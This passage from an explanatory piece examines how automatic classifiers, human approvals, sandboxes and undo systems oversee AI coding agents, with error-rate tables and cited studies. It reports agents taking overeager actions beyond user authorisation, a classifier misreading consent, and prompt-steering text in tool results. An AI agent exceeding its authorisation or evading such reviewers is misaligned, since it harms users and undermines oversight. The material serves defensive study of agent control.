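The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own action. It also leaves out the results of tool calls because they may contain text written to steer a model. Without this information, the classifier can't tell whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123" looked up that name or made it up. But when Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised.

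Such a classifier might have blocked Ines's booking as a guess by the agent, because nothing in her request mentions arriving on 11 May. It couldn't have detected the refund condition or the outdated policy, because both were in tool results.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outside services, deleting cloud storage in bulk and releasing software to production. The user can lift most blocks by describing the specific action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared project, but "force-push this branch" does. A few blocks, including the one on sending private data to outsiders, stay in place whatever the user writes.

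When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Anthropic explains that users can also write rules that always require a prompt for certain commands, and that these rules apply before the classifier does.

### Error rates on different tests

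The classifier has two stages. The first is a fast filter that produces a yes-or-no result and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model processes the same information again, this time with written reasoning. In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by staff's agents | Blocked needlessly | 8.5% | 0.4% |
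| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In the study with 1,053 paid testers, published in August, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and missed 11%. That miss rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 17%, because the March actions came from real sessions in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help, whereas the tester study used commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic was also revising the classifier during those months.

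When dangerous actions are rare, even a low rate of needless blocks can mean that most blocks are false alarms. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous and the March rates apply. Among 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. If each block interrupted the user, five in six interruptions would be false alarms. Because the block goes back to the agent instead, a false alarm usually only means that the agent has to try again.

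Automatic reviewers improve when they have more context and more precise rules. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models on 2,643 tool calls and 28 rules. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised the share of violations caught for all 23 models compared. For one of them, Jev 1.14, that share rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. The tool calls were synthetic, and Beno works for a vendor, Agent Approve.

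### Adding a person to the classifier

If the classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands, a person who also checks the commands might catch some of the ones it misses. The tester study offers a way to check this, because Anthropic reports how often the person and the classifier each blocked a command that the other allowed.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
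| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of all commands, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that the classifier missed. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding the classifier to the testers' review would have made a far larger difference, since the classifier blocked 800 of the 910 commands the testers approved.

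The testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 if their decisions had been unrelated to the classifier's. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the commands were independent cases. It corresponds to a dependence of about 0.6, slightly above "high", on the scale that nuclear engineers use for dependent checks. This is probably because the testers and the classifier were judging the same text, so a command that looked harmless to one tended to look harmless to the other. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If most of the misses came from a few commands, the 5% measures only how people responded to those few.

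Dependence is only part of the explanation. Even 16 extra blocks would have raised the catch rate to only 90.5%, because the testers rarely blocked anything.

An attentive expert could do much better. Catching half of the classifier's misses would halve the number of dangerous commands that got through. Experts working on their own projects also have information that the testers and the classifier lacked, such as which branches a colleague still needs.

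In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, or take one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. A user asked to confirm the action would know whether they had meant to allow it. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

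### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored 7 or more, a level comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions in auto mode, 2.4% did.

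These percentages don't give the rate of harm across all sessions, which also depends on how often sessions in each mode are flagged. Anthropic doesn't publish those flagging rates, but suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of 10,000 manual sessions and 3% of 10,000 auto sessions. About 6 of the 100 flagged manual sessions and about 7 of the 300 flagged auto sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. It would be worse whenever auto sessions were flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

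Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had told them not to use auto mode in place of careful review on high-stakes infrastructure, so manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm. But agents can work longer without interruption in auto mode, so each session has more chances to go wrong. Assigning users to a mode at random and grading a sample of all their sessions would avoid both problems.

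### Predicting what a user would decide

An automatic reviewer can instead try to predict what a particular user would decide. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about which personal data the assistant could share with other services. For each item, they could choose to share it always, just this time, not this time or never. Five of the questions included data that the service didn't need.

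The researchers kept only the "always" and "never" answers, which left 7,563 decisions by 181 people. Their predictor gives a language model some of a person's earlier decisions and recommendations based on people who answered similarly. It predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. Guessing that people would always share would have been correct 69% of the time, because they agreed to share in 5,244 cases.

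Without any of the user's earlier decisions, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than a rule that always shares. Decisions from one to four earlier questions raised its accuracy to 77.7%. Even with the full history, it granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. Accuracy reached 94.4% on the quarter of requests where the predictor was most confident, so a cautious product could decide those automatically but would still have to ask the user about the rest.

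Accuracy in this study means agreement with the user, so a perfect predictor would repeat the user's mistakes. Users often make poor choices, and 97% of participants shared something that the service didn't need. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary and participants believed it, they shared the data about 78% of the time.

The problem is worse with permission prompts. A program that approved everything would offer no protection, but it would look accurate because it would agree with Claude Code users on 97% of their prompts and with the testers on 86% of the clearly dangerous commands.

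*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts its independence based on the user's past decisions. When a simulated user approved 95% of requests, the system inferred that the user preferred fewer check-ins and stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans. Some signs of risk, such as changes to security-sensitive files, still triggered a check. Fixed triggers like these are useful because a high approval rate doesn't show that the user read the requests. The system would need training on audited decisions to learn which approvals were justified.

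### Sandboxes, staged changes and undo

A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach, which limits the damage from an error even if nobody notices it. Staging keeps the agent's changes provisional, and undo relies on a saved copy of the earlier state. Both still require someone to notice the error, but they can do so after the agent has acted.

This affects whether it is worth asking the user. In the earlier example of a misdirected email, asking had an expected benefit of €9.50 because the mistake would cost €200. If the mistake were instead deleting a folder, and a saved copy cut its cost to €2, asking would have an expected loss of €0.40 with the other figures unchanged, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

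Such copies are often missing. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 40% of the incident reports that showed whether the damage could be repaired involved some permanent loss. The researchers built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command changed. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a destructive side effect, such as a code-formatting tool that also deleted documents. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task, such as when a deployment script deleted the source files after copying them, but the user could still reject the changes.

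YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Its success rate was about the same in both cases.

A system can also run a command provisionally and then have a model review the effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Caper. It saves the state of the sandbox, runs the command, and gives a reviewer model a short report of the files and network connections involved. If the reviewer rejects the command, Caper restores the saved state. The paper's example is "make clean", a command that usually removes temporary files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so a reviewer that reads only the command can't tell a safe project from a dangerous one.

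They tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command damaged a file, each paired with a harmless version. Without the report, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. With the report, it blocked only 1.0% of them and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. They didn't use Anthropic's models as the agent or the classifier, so these figures don't measure the product as sold. The comparison still suggests that evidence about consequences can help a reviewer more than stricter judgment of the same text.

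Undo can't reverse effects outside the system. Restoring files doesn't recall an email, refund a payment, withdraw a public post or change back a setting on someone else's server. Undo also can't make a secret private again once the agent has passed it on. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before an agent opens sensitive files, and Caper's sandbox has no network access. The nearest equivalent of undo for Ines's agent would have been a refundable room, which company policy required but the agent failed to book.

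Sandboxes can also be combined with automatic review. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, and a separate reviewer model judges only the actions that would leave it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test, but Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating auto-review as a guarantee of security.

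### What a person's approval adds

Automatic reviewers infer what the user wants from what the user wrote. Ines's request left out the arrival date, so only she could have supplied the right one.

A user who approves an action may be giving permission for it as well as predicting that it is safe. A payment may be correct in every detail and still need the consent of the person whose money it is. Anthropic's auto mode partly reflects this by sending requests to a person instead of the classifier when a connected tool requires the user's own consent or an organisation requires approval for it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* likewise describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

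Another argument for human approval is that it makes a person responsible for the agent's actions. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the customer can expect someone to explain the decision and put things right. But a person who had no realistic chance of spotting the problem bears very little responsibility for approving it. If a company asks its staff to approve hundreds of opaque commands a day, their approval mainly lets the company blame them when something goes wrong. The argument is stronger when people review only a few important decisions and have enough time and evidence to judge them.

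The right person also has to make the decision. Ines can approve her travel dates, but she may not have the authority to exceed the company's hotel limit. A program that compared the €178 rate with the current €160 limit could have stopped the booking without asking her. A request for an exception would then go to whoever is allowed to grant one.
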